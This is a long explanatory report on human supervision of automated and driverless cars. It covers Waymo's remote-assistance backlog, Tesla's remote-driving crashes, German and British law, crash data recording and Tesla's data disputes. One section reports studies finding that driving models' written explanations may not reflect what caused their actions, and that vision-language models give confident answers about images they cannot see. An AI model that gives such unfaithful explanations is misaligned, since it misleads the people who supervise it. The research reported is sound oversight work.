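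The number of agents is very weak evidence of how often the cars ask for help, because the same staffing is consistent with very different rates. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work a total of 11,760 hours a week, and Waymo's cars drive about 4 million miles a week. If each answer took 30 seconds and the agents were never idle, they could answer one question every 2.8 miles. If they were busy a tenth of the time, they would answer one every 28 miles.

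Requests may become rarer as the software improves. Motional, another robotaxi company, told Markey that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and only about 6% by 2026. Those figures show a change in the reasons for requests, but Motional did not reveal how often its cars make them.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to almost a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But they sometimes send a request to a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to go, and that evening a great many cars sent requests at about the same time.

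Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. It also admits that the surge of requests created a backlog and that slow responses added to the congestion.

The city's account is more serious. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reported that more than 1,500 Waymos stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes and that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. One car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that caused the power cut. Fortune reported that Waymo operated hundreds of cars in the city, so the 1,500 figure may count some cars more than once.

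Requests for help can quickly form a queue, for example if 1,500 cars ask at the same moment and each answer takes one minute.

1,500 requests × 1 minute / 70 agents ≈ 21 minutes

If the cars all requested help at once and each answer took one minute, the last car would wait about 21 minutes and the average car about half as long. This estimate also assumes that all 70 agents served one city, although Waymo gave 70 as a worldwide figure, and did so two months later.

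On an ordinary day the same staff could cope easily. If each of 3,000 cars needed a minute of help every two hours, about 25 agents would be busy on average. A few agents can serve many cars because the cars usually need help at different times, but a power cut gives hundreds of them the same problem at once.

The requests actually arrived over several hours. Suppose 1,000 cars each reach a dark signal every three minutes and ask for confirmation at one in four. They send 83 requests a minute, but 70 agents can answer only 70 a minute, so after an hour about 800 cars are waiting. If the cars ask at one signal in five instead, they send 67 requests a minute and the agents can barely keep up.

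That sensitivity makes Waymo's main remedy reasonable. The company is giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they cross junctions with unlit traffic lights more decisively, with fewer requests for confirmation. Waymo says it adopted the confirmations out of caution early in its deployment, when its fleet was smaller. Fewer requests also give people fewer chances to catch a mistake, so the remedy is safe only if the software is good at crossing these junctions.

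During the power cut, Waymo suspended its service, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves. Afterwards it promised better emergency procedures and more training for emergency crews. At a city hearing in March 2026, it apologised and described a new system for handling the most urgent problems first. It would not say how many remote operators it has per car or when it would have more capacity.

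Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune that this was an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars began having trouble. A remote agent sees only one car's problem at a time, so somebody also has to watch the whole fleet and have the authority to stop it.

### Driving by remote control

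A remote driver could have moved some of the stranded cars without waiting for a person to reach them. In its letter to Markey, Tesla gives a similar reason for allowing remote driving, calling it a last resort for moving a car out of a bad position. An operator may take control only at 2 mph or less, and the car then limits the speed to 10 mph. In a mass breakdown, though, remote driving would probably make the queue for remote help longer, because steering a car out of a junction takes more time than answering a question.

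Tesla's crash reports describe five collisions that happened during remote driving. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* gives most of the details in its summary of Electrek's analysis of data released in September 2026.

| Date | Place | What the car hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Austin | A metal fence, after mounting the kerb | 8 mph |
| January 2026 | Austin | A barrier at a construction site | 9 mph |
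| May 2026 | Houston | A tree stump | 2 mph |
| August 2026 | Dallas | A parked SUV | 0.4 mph |
| August 2026 | Austin | A dumpster | 1 mph |

The Houston car had got stuck in a dead-end street, and Electrek (2026) reports that the crash damaged only its bumper. In Dallas, the operator was trying to drive between the SUV and a concrete mixer. In the August crash in Austin, the operator was trying to drive between the dumpster and a utility pole. According to Motorhead, four of the five cars had stopped or could not proceed on their own before the operator took over. Remote drivers therefore tend to start with an awkward manoeuvre that the software has failed to complete.

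Network delay probably doesn't explain the slowest of these crashes. Research cited by Markey's office suggests that a delay of 0.3 seconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car at 10 mph travels 1.3 metres in that time, but at 0.4 mph it travels 5 centimetres. The Dallas operator more likely misjudged a narrow gap while watching on a screen, although the published account doesn't establish this.

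A safety monitor was in the car during the two fastest crashes, and the monitor in the July 2025 crash had asked for help. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that the monitor was behind the wheel both times, but Jacobs describes the Austin monitors of 2025 as sitting in the front passenger seat. If the July monitor sat there, they may have had no brake pedal to press as the remote operator drove towards the fence. It isn't clear whether a monitor could overrule a remote operator at all.

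Companies file these reports only after crashes, so every takeover in them ended in a collision, as Loynds notes. Tesla does not publish how often its operators take over, so the crash rate per takeover is unknown. Five crashes in 50 takeovers would be an alarming rate of 10%, while five in 10,000 would be 0.05%. At the speeds involved, most of the damage is to bumpers and fences.

By November 2026, Tesla's robotaxis had crashed 43 times, and the number of crashes under remote driving was still five, according to the newsletter Motorhead. It found no crashes under remote driving in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox since 2021, which is to be expected because both companies say they don't drive their cars remotely.

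### Waymo's record without a human override

Waymo told Markey that in its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. This suggests that safety does not depend on a person who could override the car in an emergency.

Waymo did this analysis itself, and the result depends partly on how it estimated the human rate. But unlike Tesla in its early reports, Waymo does not redact its crash descriptions, so outsiders can check more of the work. The analysis also covers about 250 times the distance that Tesla's monitored cars had driven by November 2025. A 90% difference over that distance is hard to attribute entirely to the choice of comparison.

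A distance of 127 million miles is still too short to measure deaths well. At the US average of roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, about 1.5 deaths would be expected over that distance. The figures for serious crashes also leave out some of the problems that remote operators deal with, such as the delayed ambulance and the school bus incident in Austin, neither of which involved a crash.

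The record counts serious injuries, while Tesla's nine crashes were mostly minor collisions, so the two can't be compared directly. But the record does show that a car with good enough software can have a good crash record without anyone ready to brake for it. It doesn't show that safety monitors are useless. Waymo still employs professional drivers to validate its technology, and a company needs a way to find dangerous errors before it removes the person who can correct them.

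Engineers also have to design the car for cases when remote help fails. Interiano says that if an Aurora driverless truck requests help and nobody responds, it should still be safe, for example by pulling off the motorway. But experience in San Francisco showed that a car can still block an ambulance when it stops to protect its passengers.

### German and British rules

Germany and Britain have passed laws for driverless cars, and both assign someone to look after the car without expecting that person to drive it.

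Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow driverless cars in approved areas. Each car must have a technical supervisor, a person who can approve manoeuvres and deactivate the driving system from outside the car. If a broken-down van blocks the lane and the car can pass only by crossing a solid line, the car must stop safely, propose a manoeuvre and send the supervisor enough information to decide whether to approve it. If the supervisor orders a manoeuvre that would endanger someone, the car must refuse.

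The supervisor can deactivate the system at any time, and the car then brings itself to a safe stop. This override is of limited use in an emergency because the law does not require the supervisor to watch the car continuously. The car has to signal the need for deactivation early enough for the supervisor to respond, and it would send no signal in a silent failure.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further in separating supervision from consultation. It does not count a vehicle as driving itself if a person is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". A company could not get its cars authorised as self-driving if they needed remote staff to watch the road and be ready to brake.

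The Act provides for a licensed operator on journeys with no "user in charge", meaning nobody in the vehicle who could be asked to take over. The operator, normally a company, is responsible for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. Passengers on these journeys have no duty to supervise the car. Many of the details depend on later regulations, and in 2025 the government planned to have the full system working in the second half of 2027.

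The German law gives powers and duties to an individual, while the British one gives more of the responsibility to an organisation. The British approach suits a failure like the one in San Francisco, where the agents may each have worked as fast as they could and still fallen behind. Only the company could have hired more agents, changed the software or taken the cars off the road sooner. Neither Act limits how many cars one person may look after, and a number that is manageable on an ordinary day may be far too high in a power cut.

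## Data and software the supervisor cannot see

A company that has to answer for its driverless cars, as British law intends, must be able to find out why a car acted as it did, and so must anyone who investigates a crash. The person in the driver's seat usually can't, because the information behind a single decision comes from several places, many of them outside the car. *The system of autono-mobility* (Iapaolo, 2023) argues that a self-driving car is part of a larger system that includes maps, training data, roads and laws. The car's behaviour is predictable at a high level, such as the trip from A to B, but not moment by moment.

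### One change of speed, traced to its sources

If Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control is on, the Ford Mach-E, a Level 2 car, can slow down when the speed limit falls at roadworks, for example from 55 to 45 mph. The NTSB's report on the two fatal BlueCruise crashes describes how this works.

A camera behind the windscreen photographs the sign, and software turns the picture into the number 45. In most modern cars, engineers trained this software on examples instead of writing a rule for every case. The Ford also has another company's detailed map of road geometry, large structures and traffic signs. If the camera and the map give different limits, the Ford uses the camera's reading. But if a lorry hides the sign, the car may have only the map, which may still contain the old limit. A driver who notices that the car hasn't slowed down can't tell whether the camera missed the sign, the map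 was out of date or the function was off.

Some cars receive traffic, weather or road-closure information over the network, and after a power cut in San Francisco, Waymo decided to send its cars information about power cuts too. The learned software depends on its training data, much of which may come from customers' cars. At Tesla, workers label road markings and other details in videos from these cars, according to Senator Markey's office. If the training data contains few temporary signs, the software may misread them, but nobody could discover this by inspecting the car. An update can also change the software or the map overnight.

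| Source | Who holds it | What a driver or remote operator sees | What an investigator can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras and radar | The car, often only briefly, and the maker if the car uploads it | The driver sees the road, and a remote operator sees camera images | A few seconds of data, if the car stored it |
| Learned software | The maker or its supplier | At best, a display of detected objects and the planned path | The version number, and more if the maker helps |
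| Detailed map | The map company, the maker and the car | A simpler navigation map | The map version, if someone kept a record |
| Traffic and weather data | The company that provides it, and often the maker | Route warnings | The provider's logs, if they still exist |
| Training data | The maker | Nothing | Whatever the maker hands over or a court orders |
| Updates | The maker | A short description of the changes | The update history, usually from the maker |

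A car may hold information that would matter to its supervisor but not display it. In the 2019 Key Largo crash at issue in the Benavides case, the car's map marked the area as a restricted zone for Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers. Autopilot stayed on anyway, according to Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* (2025), which draws on the trial transcripts. Tesla (2025), in a motion asking the court to overturn the verdict, argues that the driver knew the road well and had braked for its stop sign dozens of times. If so, he would have learned little from seeing the mark, and it matters more that the car could have used it to restrict Autopilot.

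### Written rules and trained networks

In a modular driving system, separate programs detect objects, predict where they will go, plan a path, and operate the steering and brakes. The programs exchange information that a person can read, such as "stationary vehicle, 120 metres ahead". This is why investigators could establish that Uber's software kept reclassifying Elaine Herzberg before the car hit her.

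An end-to-end system uses one large network to turn camera images into a path or into steering and braking commands. Engineers train it on recordings of driving, adjusting its internal numbers until its output resembles what good drivers did. According to Tesla's release notes for version 12 of Full Self-Driving, a single network trained on millions of video clips replaced more than 300,000 lines of code for driving on city streets. Such a network can use details that a list of detected objects would leave out and handle situations nobody wrote a rule for.

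The disadvantage of an end-to-end network is that its limits are harder to describe. Ford's 65 mph rule was easy to state because an engineer had written it. If a network tended to miss stopped vehicles at high speed, no line of code would show it. Engineers would have to discover the weakness by testing, and it might depend on a combination of speed, light, background and the stopped vehicle's shape.

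Even a crude search for such combinations is a lot of work. Five speeds, 4 kinds of light, 4 kinds of weather, 10 obstacles and 5 types of road make 4,000 combinations. A maker needs about 300 tests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate in just one of them is below 1%.

4,000 × 300 = 1.2 million tests

A simulator can run that many tests, but the results are only as accurate as the simulation. A new version of the software may need to be tested again. The maker would then have to summarise the results in a form a driver can remember.

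The two designs differ less in practice than in principle. Modular systems also contain learned parts, and Ford couldn't have listed every situation in which its automatic emergency braking would reach the confidence level needed to brake. An end-to-end system can produce a list of objects as an extra output, and its maker can add fixed rules, such as a maximum speed. Such a list helps engineers, but an object on it may not have affected the path the network produced.

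### Driving models that explain themselves

Some newer driving models generate written explanations of their decisions. Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1, described in a 2025 paper, generates a short explanation of what it is about to do and plans a path to match. Its developers trained it on examples that link each driving decision to its causes in the scene. They report that it planned up to 12% more accurately in difficult cases than a version that produced only a path. Further training improved the consistency between its explanations and its actions by 37%.

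An explanation can fit a car's action without describing its cause. Suppose a car slows down behind a van near a pedestrian crossing and displays "slowing for pedestrian". If the software was responding to the van, the car may not slow down for the next pedestrian when no van is ahead, and the driver will have learned to trust it at crossings for no good reason.

To test whether a model's explanation influences its driving, researchers can remove the explanation and see what changes. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) did this with models trained to reason in words before planning a path. Removing the reasoning made little difference to the quality of the plans, while removing information about the car's own motion and route made them much worse. The paper suggests that the reasoning was a by-product of training and did not guide the planning.

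Models other than those in that study may behave differently. Nvidia's results suggest that explanations can improve driving, but learning from explanations could make a network better in general even if the explanation it writes for a particular action isn't the reason for that action.

An explanation can also be wrong about the road. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025) tested 12 models that process images and text on driving questions. The models often produced plausible answers even when the images were degraded or missing, apparently from general knowledge or clues in the question. A driver would be better off with no explanation than with a confident description of a road the cameras hadn't captured clearly.

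Even a correct explanation may come too late. A person reading about four words per second needs 2.5 seconds to read ten words, which is longer than the 2.1-second time budget in the earlier motorway example. Written explanations are more likely to help engineers, investigators or a remote assistant dealing with a stopped car.

### What the Fords stored

NTSB investigators could time the distraction alerts in the two Ford crashes because both cars happened to be in a programme in which Ford collects this data from a limited number of randomly selected vehicles. The driver-monitoring module in each car kept data from only the last five seconds before the crash, and both drivers had received their last alert before those five seconds.

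In San Antonio, the module that should have stored sensor detections and pictures of the road ahead recorded nothing about the crash, and the NTSB couldn't determine why. Ford suggested that the car had suddenly lost power, but its hazard lights were flashing when the police arrived. In Philadelphia, the same type of module worked, but Ford had designed it to keep only the last two seconds of data before a crash, which covers 65 metres at 72 mph.

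None of the recorders stored whether Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control was on or which speed limit it had detected, so there are two possible explanations for how the Philadelphia car could do 72 mph in a 45 mph zone. The function may have been off. Or it may have been on, with the driver's tolerance set to 20 mph over the limit, but still using the 55 mph limit from before the roadworks, which would have allowed 75 mph. Requiring drivers to keep the function on would prevent the first problem but not the second.

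Investigators also needed Ford to decrypt the data before they could read it. For the driver-monitoring data, Ford needed a special tool from the supplier. The NTSB said that without Ford's help, neither it nor the police could have determined even whether BlueCruise was on.

### Crashes that makers hear about late

Ford heard about both crashes late because the data its cars transmitted for its own programmes did not show whether an airbag had deployed. The cars had a feature that calls the emergency services after a crash, but it was off by default. It was on in the Philadelphia crash and began calling about two seconds afterwards, but took about seven minutes to complete the call. The information it sent did not show whether BlueCruise was active.

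Carmakers must report certain Level 2 crashes to NHTSA, but they can report only those they know about. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 incidents, about 85% of the total. Nine other carmakers reported fewer than ten each, although more than half of new cars from the major makers had Level 2 equipment by the 2023 model year. The NTSB concluded that the database probably doesn't show the full extent of these crashes.

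Much of the difference comes from telematics, the wireless transmission of data from car to maker. Tesla learned of 83% of its reported incidents through telematics. The NTSB's percentages imply that Tesla learned of roughly 420 incidents in other ways, such as complaints, compared with about 320 for all other carmakers combined. Tesla's lead is much smaller by this measure, though still large for one company. The database lacks the data needed to explain the rest, because NHTSA doesn't require companies to report how many miles their systems drive.

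The NTSB has recommended that NHTSA require new cars with Level 2 capability to notify the manufacturer of any crash the manufacturer must report. It also wants these cars to record at least whether the Level 2 system was available, whether it was on or had blocked an attempt to switch it on, what alerts it gave and whether it had any faults. The NTSB made similar recommendations in 2017, after the first fatal Autopilot crash it investigated. NHTSA planned to start work on such a rule in 2024 but dropped the plan in 2025.

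The data on the NTSB's minimum list would show whether the system was on and whether it had alerted the driver. The list doesn't explicitly include the objects the system had detected, the speed limit it was using or its software version. Without that information, investigators might not be able to tell why a car that was driving itself failed to brake.

### What recorders must keep

An event data recorder stores a car's movements around a crash, such as its speed, whether the driver braked and how sharply it slowed. American law doesn't require these recorders, but nearly all new cars have them, and any recorder must meet federal standards. In 2024, NHTSA increased the data required before a crash from 5 seconds to 20, and from two readings a second to ten. The standards still don't require any record of the automation.

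The European Union requires all new cars to have recorders that store the status of safety and accident-avoidance systems. These systems include adaptive cruise control and automatic steering, as the NTSB points out, so the European data effectively covers Level 2 automation.

UN Regulation 157 requires cars with Level 3 lane-keeping systems to have a second recorder, called a data storage system for automated driving. It logs each time the lane-keeping system switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre or a minimal risk manoeuvre, or has a serious failure. Each entry has a date and time, and must be traceable to the software version in use. The log can show whether the car prompted the driver and when the driver responded, but the regulation doesn't require it to store what the sensors detected.

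German law requires the keepers of driverless cars to store more data, including weather conditions, the software version, network delay and any commands sent to the car from outside. If a car crashes during remote assistance, these records should help investigators tell whether bad advice or a slow connection caused it.

A software update can make a failure impossible to reproduce. To reconstruct a decision exactly, an engineer needs the sensor data, the software and the map as they were at the time. UN Regulation 156 requires makers to document their updates and tell owners what has changed, but the United States doesn't apply it. In the Ford crashes, the cars still had their original BlueCruise software, which was also the latest version. But a car that receives monthly updates could be running different software by the time investigators test it.

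### The redacted robotaxi reports

Until May 2026, Tesla redacted the description of every robotaxi crash it reported to NHTSA, claiming that the descriptions were confidential business information. It argued that competitors could use them to judge its progress, which would harm it financially. According to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*, no other operator of automated vehicles redacted its descriptions this way. Tesla then refiled all 17 reports with the descriptions visible.

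Some of the descriptions helped Tesla. In six of the crashes, its car was standing still when another road user hit it. In five others, the car hit or clipped something, such as a metal chain, a pole or a trailer hitch, while the software was driving. With only a count of 17 crashes, outsiders couldn't tell these cases apart, so the redactions made it harder for them to find faults in the software and to see when it wasn't at fault.

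The descriptions also revealed the first two crashes of remotely driven cars. Outsiders could not have identified these crashes from the reports' standard fields, because Tesla either left the operator field blank or listed someone inside the car. Electrek found that Tesla first listed a remote operator in that field in its report on the later Houston crash.

Tesla may still be redacting details about the Level 2 cars it sells. Senator Markey's office made this complaint in a June 2026 letter and asked why NHTSA allows it, since the agency reviews confidentiality claims and can apparently reject them. But the letter's source for Tesla's practice is from November 2025, so it can't show what Tesla did after May.

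### The missing file in the Benavides case

Within minutes of the crash in Key Largo, the Tesla sent the company a file that showed what its cameras had detected. The car received confirmation and marked its own copy for deletion. The police and the plaintiffs went more than five years without the file.

Thadani and Siddiqui describe in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* how the data was eventually obtained. In June 2019, a police investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him that the data was corrupted. The technician later swore that he had never switched on the computer containing the data, but Tesla withdrew this testimony after finding evidence against it. An expert for the plaintiffs said that switching the computer on could have endangered the data by starting a software update.

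In October 2024, a hacker working with the plaintiffs examined a copy of the computer's memory. Within minutes he found the data and confirmation that Tesla had received it. A Tesla engineer testified that someone at the company had probably deleted Tesla's own copy, but Electrek reports that Tesla eventually produced the file, with logs showing that its server had stored it since the evening of the crash.

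Electrek accuses Tesla of lying, but the judge found insufficient evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose. She still ordered it to repay what the plaintiffs had spent on retrieving the data. Tesla's lawyer called the company "clumsy" and said that it had no reason to hide evidence that helped its case. In February 2026, the judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Tesla's appeal was pending in July, when business groups supported it in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026).

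At the trial, Tesla used the data to argue that an attentive driver would have had time to react, and the plaintiffs used it to argue that the car failed to warn its driver that the road was ending. In a video made from the data, the software detects the parked vehicle from about 170 feet (52 metres) away. At 62 mph, with the same assumptions as in earlier examples, an attentive driver needs about 96 metres to react and stop. An alert when the software detected the vehicle would therefore have come too late to prevent the crash, but a warning based on the map could have come much earlier.

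Tesla adds that the car had detected the vehicle only in "shadow mode", in which software gathers data for developing future features but can't brake or steer. A recorded detection therefore doesn't prove that the braking software could have used it. Investigators need to know what each part of the system recorded and how the parts were connected.

### What a driver needs and what a regulator needs

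Drivers can supervise software they can't see into. The drivers in the Phoenix experiment corrected sudden steering errors without knowing what had caused them. A driver needs a reliable sign of when to act, and that sign can be useful even without an explanation.

Suppose again that a car mishandles one hazard in 1,000, and that it has a warning light that comes on for 90% of the hazards the car will mishandle and 1% of those it will handle correctly. Over 1,000 hazards, the light comes on about 11 times, and only about one of these is a real failure. But a driver who takes over whenever the light comes on, and has enough time to act, will catch 90% of the failures with about 11 interventions, instead of the 1,000 it would take to intervene at every hazard.

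Such a light is hard to build for silent failures. In Philadelphia, the Ford's software registered the stopped car too late to warn anyone, and a light controlled by the same software would probably have come on too late. Access to the network's internal numbers wouldn't have helped the driver either. A plain statement of the 65 mph rule would have been more useful, because it doesn't depend on the car detecting anything.

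Regulators and investigators have more time than drivers but can't watch the road, so they depend on records. If a maker doesn't record whether a function was on, even experts can't recover that information later. Regulators also need the number of miles driven, because a count of crashes alone doesn't show how safe a company's cars are.

### Reasons for secrecy

Carmakers have legitimate reasons to keep some of this information private. A trained network is expensive to develop, and a competitor could learn from its design or training data. But a regulator can examine confidential material without publishing it. Tesla's argument that even crash descriptions would reveal its progress is weak, because a description of a car hitting a metal chain reveals very little about how the software works, and Tesla's competitors were already publishing their own crash descriptions.

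Privacy is a stronger objection, since a car's data can reveal where people go and what they do inside. Ford's driver-monitoring module stored a photograph of each driver. Ford asks for consent to share data when an owner first activates BlueCruise. The owner can later withdraw consent and keep using the system, so a voluntary scheme will miss some crashes. A rule limited to crashes would need much less data than continuous tracking. European event data recorders must not store information that identifies the individual car or its owner, so a legal duty to record can include privacy protections.

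A short record of the system's status would also take up little space. Storing 50 values of four bytes each, ten times a second for 20 seconds, takes

50 × 4 × 10 × 20 = 40,000 bytes

or 40 kilobytes, far less than a typical phone photograph. Video needs much more space, so makers have a better case for limiting how much of it they keep.

Makers also encrypt crash data because someone who breaks into a car's computer might alter the evidence or tamper with the car. But investigators then cannot read the data unless they have a lawful way to do so. The hacker in the Benavides case said that Tesla has since tightened its controls and that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today. A maker could keep that protection and still give authorised investigators a tool to read, but not change, the records.

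## Aids and rules meant to make supervision work

Better crash records help engineers and regulators only after a crash. Other measures are meant to help the supervisor beforehand by keeping the driver watching, helping the driver predict what the car will do, giving the driver more time, or letting the car act by itself.

In *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?*, Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues (2019) sorted recommendations from influential studies on keeping supervisors attentive. Around 70% or more of the studies recommended supporting people's understanding of the system, or making better use of information from their surroundings. About half recommended training people or giving them less to supervise. Fewer than 5% recommended avoiding human supervision altogether, but researchers who set out to improve supervision are unlikely to recommend abandoning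 it.

### Keeping the driver's eyes on the road

A driver monitoring system estimates whether the driver is attentive and alerts a driver who seems inattentive. If the driver stays inattentive, the alerts become more insistent, and the system may eventually stop the driver from using the automation for a while (a lockout).

Early systems for monitoring drivers' attention were indirect and slow to respond. Among seven makes of Level 2 car from about 2017, Cabrall and colleagues found only one, GM's Cadillac, that used a camera to watch the driver. Most of the others judged attention mainly from the steering. Tesla's system had the most warning stages, but its first beeps came about 15 seconds after the first visual warning, and the car began to slow down after about 30 seconds. At 120 km/h, a car travels 500 metres in 15 seconds and a kilometre in 30.

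Alerts change drivers' behaviour. The Volvo drivers who got reminders and fuller instructions watched the road more. The people who drove a Tesla for a month let fewer warnings escalate, but they also learned how much inattention the system allowed.

A brief glance at the road is enough to reset a simple timer, as the San Antonio crash showed. The NTSB has therefore asked NHTSA to require monitors that warn drivers when short glances away from the road add up. Euro NCAP, the European safety-rating programme for new cars, already tests for this. In one of its distraction scenarios, the driver looks away for a total of 10 seconds within 30. The NTSB estimates that the San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before the crash, so a monitor with that limit should have warned him.

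Even a perfect gaze monitor can show only that the driver is in a position to see the hazard. Nearly all the Volvo drivers who crashed were looking towards the object in the last two seconds. A driver who is about to brake and one who is waiting for the car to brake may look identical to a camera. The best sign that a driver has understood is an early movement of the foot or hands, but a driver who is already responding no longer needs the monitor.

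Current systems also check whether the driver could act. In the Netherlands, Tesla's system checks that the driver's hands are free to take the wheel, according to RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority. UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring* describes a later update that warns earlier, counts distraction during a manoeuvre as a full violation, and requires hands on the wheel above 130 km/h. These checks should shorten the time a driver needs once they decide to intervene, but they don't help a driver who sees a parked lorry and assumes that the car has detected it too.

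### Telling the driver what the car can do

A display of the car's confidence is meant to show the driver when that confidence is falling, so that the driver can prepare before anything goes wrong.

In *Presenting system uncertainty in automotive UIs for supporting trust calibration in autonomous driving* (2013), Helldin, Falkman and colleagues tested a display that continuously showed how well a self-driving car was coping. They put 59 Swedish drivers in a simulator where the car drove itself through snow, and showed the display to one group. Those drivers took control faster on average when they needed to, and trusted the car less, than drivers without the display. They also spent more time looking at things other than the road.

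That result is good if the display is reliable, because drivers can relax when the system is working well. It would be dangerous in a silent failure, when the system is wrong but gives no warning. Software can measure the effect of snow on the car's sensors, but if it misclassifies a lorry as open road, the display may show high confidence. A driver who has learned to watch the display instead of the road would then be worse off than one with no display.

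Training does not depend on the car detecting its own failures, but its results have been disappointing. Some of the trained Volvo drivers still hit the obstacle, and training made no measurable difference to response times in the Virginia trial. These trials tested short, general lessons and did not include the repeated emergency practice that Bainbridge recommended for plant operators.

An accurate name is the simplest way to help drivers predict what a system will do. In a 2019 survey, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) asked about 2,000 American drivers about five Level 2 systems, giving them only the names. For Autopilot, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with a third or fewer for each of the others. The survey measured first impressions, which may fade once a person owns the car.

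In October 2026, Tesla renamed Full Self-Driving (Supervised) to Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. The German transport ministry had called the old name misleading, according to Fakti.bg's *EU postpones discussion on Tesla's Autopilot*. Tesla still uses the old name in the United States. Drivers can learn from the new name that they are responsible, but they could not learn from any name which hazards the car will miss.

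### More time, and help with the controls

An earlier warning leaves more time to act, but it is also more likely to be false because sensors are less certain at long range. Automatic emergency braking avoids part of this problem because it can activate later than a warning, which has to leave time for a human to react.

Jessica Cicchino of the IIHS compared police-reported crashes of cars with and without collision warnings and automatic emergency braking. In 2017 she reported that warnings alone reduced rear-end crashes by 27%, and warnings combined with automatic braking reduced them by 50%. The drivers in her study were driving by hand. Emergency braking may help a Level 2 driver less, because it may miss the same hazard that the automation missed, as happened in both Ford crashes.

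Shared steering keeps the driver's hands in use by adding a force to the wheel that the driver can follow or push against. Some versions guide the driver all the time, while others act only when the car strays too far from the middle of the lane. *Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control* (Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2015 experiment by Petermeijer and colleagues in favour of the second type. Drivers who had continuous guidance became complacent and did worse afterwards, and guidance given only when needed avoided this.

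A safe stop is for a driver who doesn't respond to anything. It limits the harm when the driver has fainted or fallen asleep, if the car detects this. It doesn't help when the car has failed to detect an obstacle.

### Reversing the roles

Automation that helps only when needed can do much more than assist with steering. Cabrall and colleagues, at Delft University of Technology, compared asking people to supervise automation with having them drive while the automation stepped in when they were distracted.

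The researchers recruited 91 students for a desktop simulator experiment, excluded two, and divided the rest into seven groups of 12 or 13. While driving or supervising, everyone had to repeat numbers from a laptop placed to one side, which scored them as they went. After about a minute, a fallen tree blocked the road, leaving around 5 seconds to respond. A minute later, a stalled motorcycle blocked it, leaving about 2 seconds. The researchers had programmed the automation to drive straight through both obstacles.

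Two groups supervised the automation, one with hands off the wheel and one with a hand on it. Four groups drove by hand with an automated backup. In two of these, the car took over whenever an eye tracker found that the driver had looked away for too long, then centred itself in the lane and gradually slowed down. In the other two, it took over only if it also predicted that the car was about to leave the road or hit something. Within each of these pairs, one group could see when the backup was active and the other did not know it existed. The last group drove without any automation.

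Each person met two hazards, and the totals below count both. The collision totals for the backup groups are the sums of the separate groups' figures.

| Who drove | Hazards met | No attempt to respond | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, with a supervisor's hands off the wheel | 26 | 12 | At least 12 |
| Car, with a supervisor's hand on the wheel | 26 | 4 | At least 4 |
| Human, with backup triggered by gaze | 52 | 0 | 12 |
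| Human, with backup triggered by gaze and a predicted conflict | 50 | 3 | 33 |
| Human alone | 24 | None | 0 |

The main result favours the reversal. Supervisors failed to respond to 16 of 52 hazards (31%), while drivers with a backup made no attempt to avoid 3 of 102 (3%). Supervisors also looked away from the road about 75% of the time. Drivers with a backup did so 54% of the time, almost the same as people driving without automation, so having to drive seems to have kept them about as attentive as usual.

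The drivers with a backup still hit 45 of the 102 hazards, while those with no automation hit none. In 19 of those collisions, the driver was trying to avoid the hazard but could not get control back. Cabrall and colleagues attributed another 18 to malfunctions, such as the automation keeping control from an attentive driver. In five others, the researchers could not tell whether the driver was aware of the hazard, and in the last three, the driver was not trying to avoid it.

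A programming mistake made this worse by doubling the tracker's time limits. The car returned control only after the driver had watched the road for 4 seconds, but the motorcycle left only 2 seconds to respond. A driver who looked up as soon as it appeared could therefore see and understand the hazard but still be unable to override the car, because the backup meant to counter inattention had locked them out.

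Cabrall and colleagues compared the two types of backup and concluded that using predicted conflict as well as gaze cut unnecessary interventions without harming safety, which they judged by time spent off the road. But drivers with the combined backup collided in 66% of encounters, compared with 23% for those whose backup used gaze alone. Part of the gap may come from speed. At 70 km/h, the motorcycle would have been over 2,300 metres along the route. The gaze-only backup kept slowing drivers down, and they covered only 1,937 metres on average, so many of them may never have reached it.

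In the Delft experiment, holding the wheel helped supervisors respond to the tree. Of the 13 people with a hand on the wheel, 2 failed to respond, compared with 10 of the 13 with hands off, though both groups looked away as much. By the later motorcycle event, two people in each group did nothing. The Volvo experiments found no such benefit, but they measured crashes, whereas the Delft figures include any steering or braking, even attempts that came too late.

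The students drove for less than three minutes in a simulator whose handling some called slippery. The researchers sensibly advise against reading the percentages as real-world rates. The study supports the narrower conclusions that people who are driving notice more than people who are supervising, and that a backup must hand control back quickly.

Hiding the backup to keep people from relying on it too much made no measurable difference. It would also be hard to keep the backup secret from owners for long, and hidden interventions would make a car harder to predict.

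### What UN Regulation 171 asks

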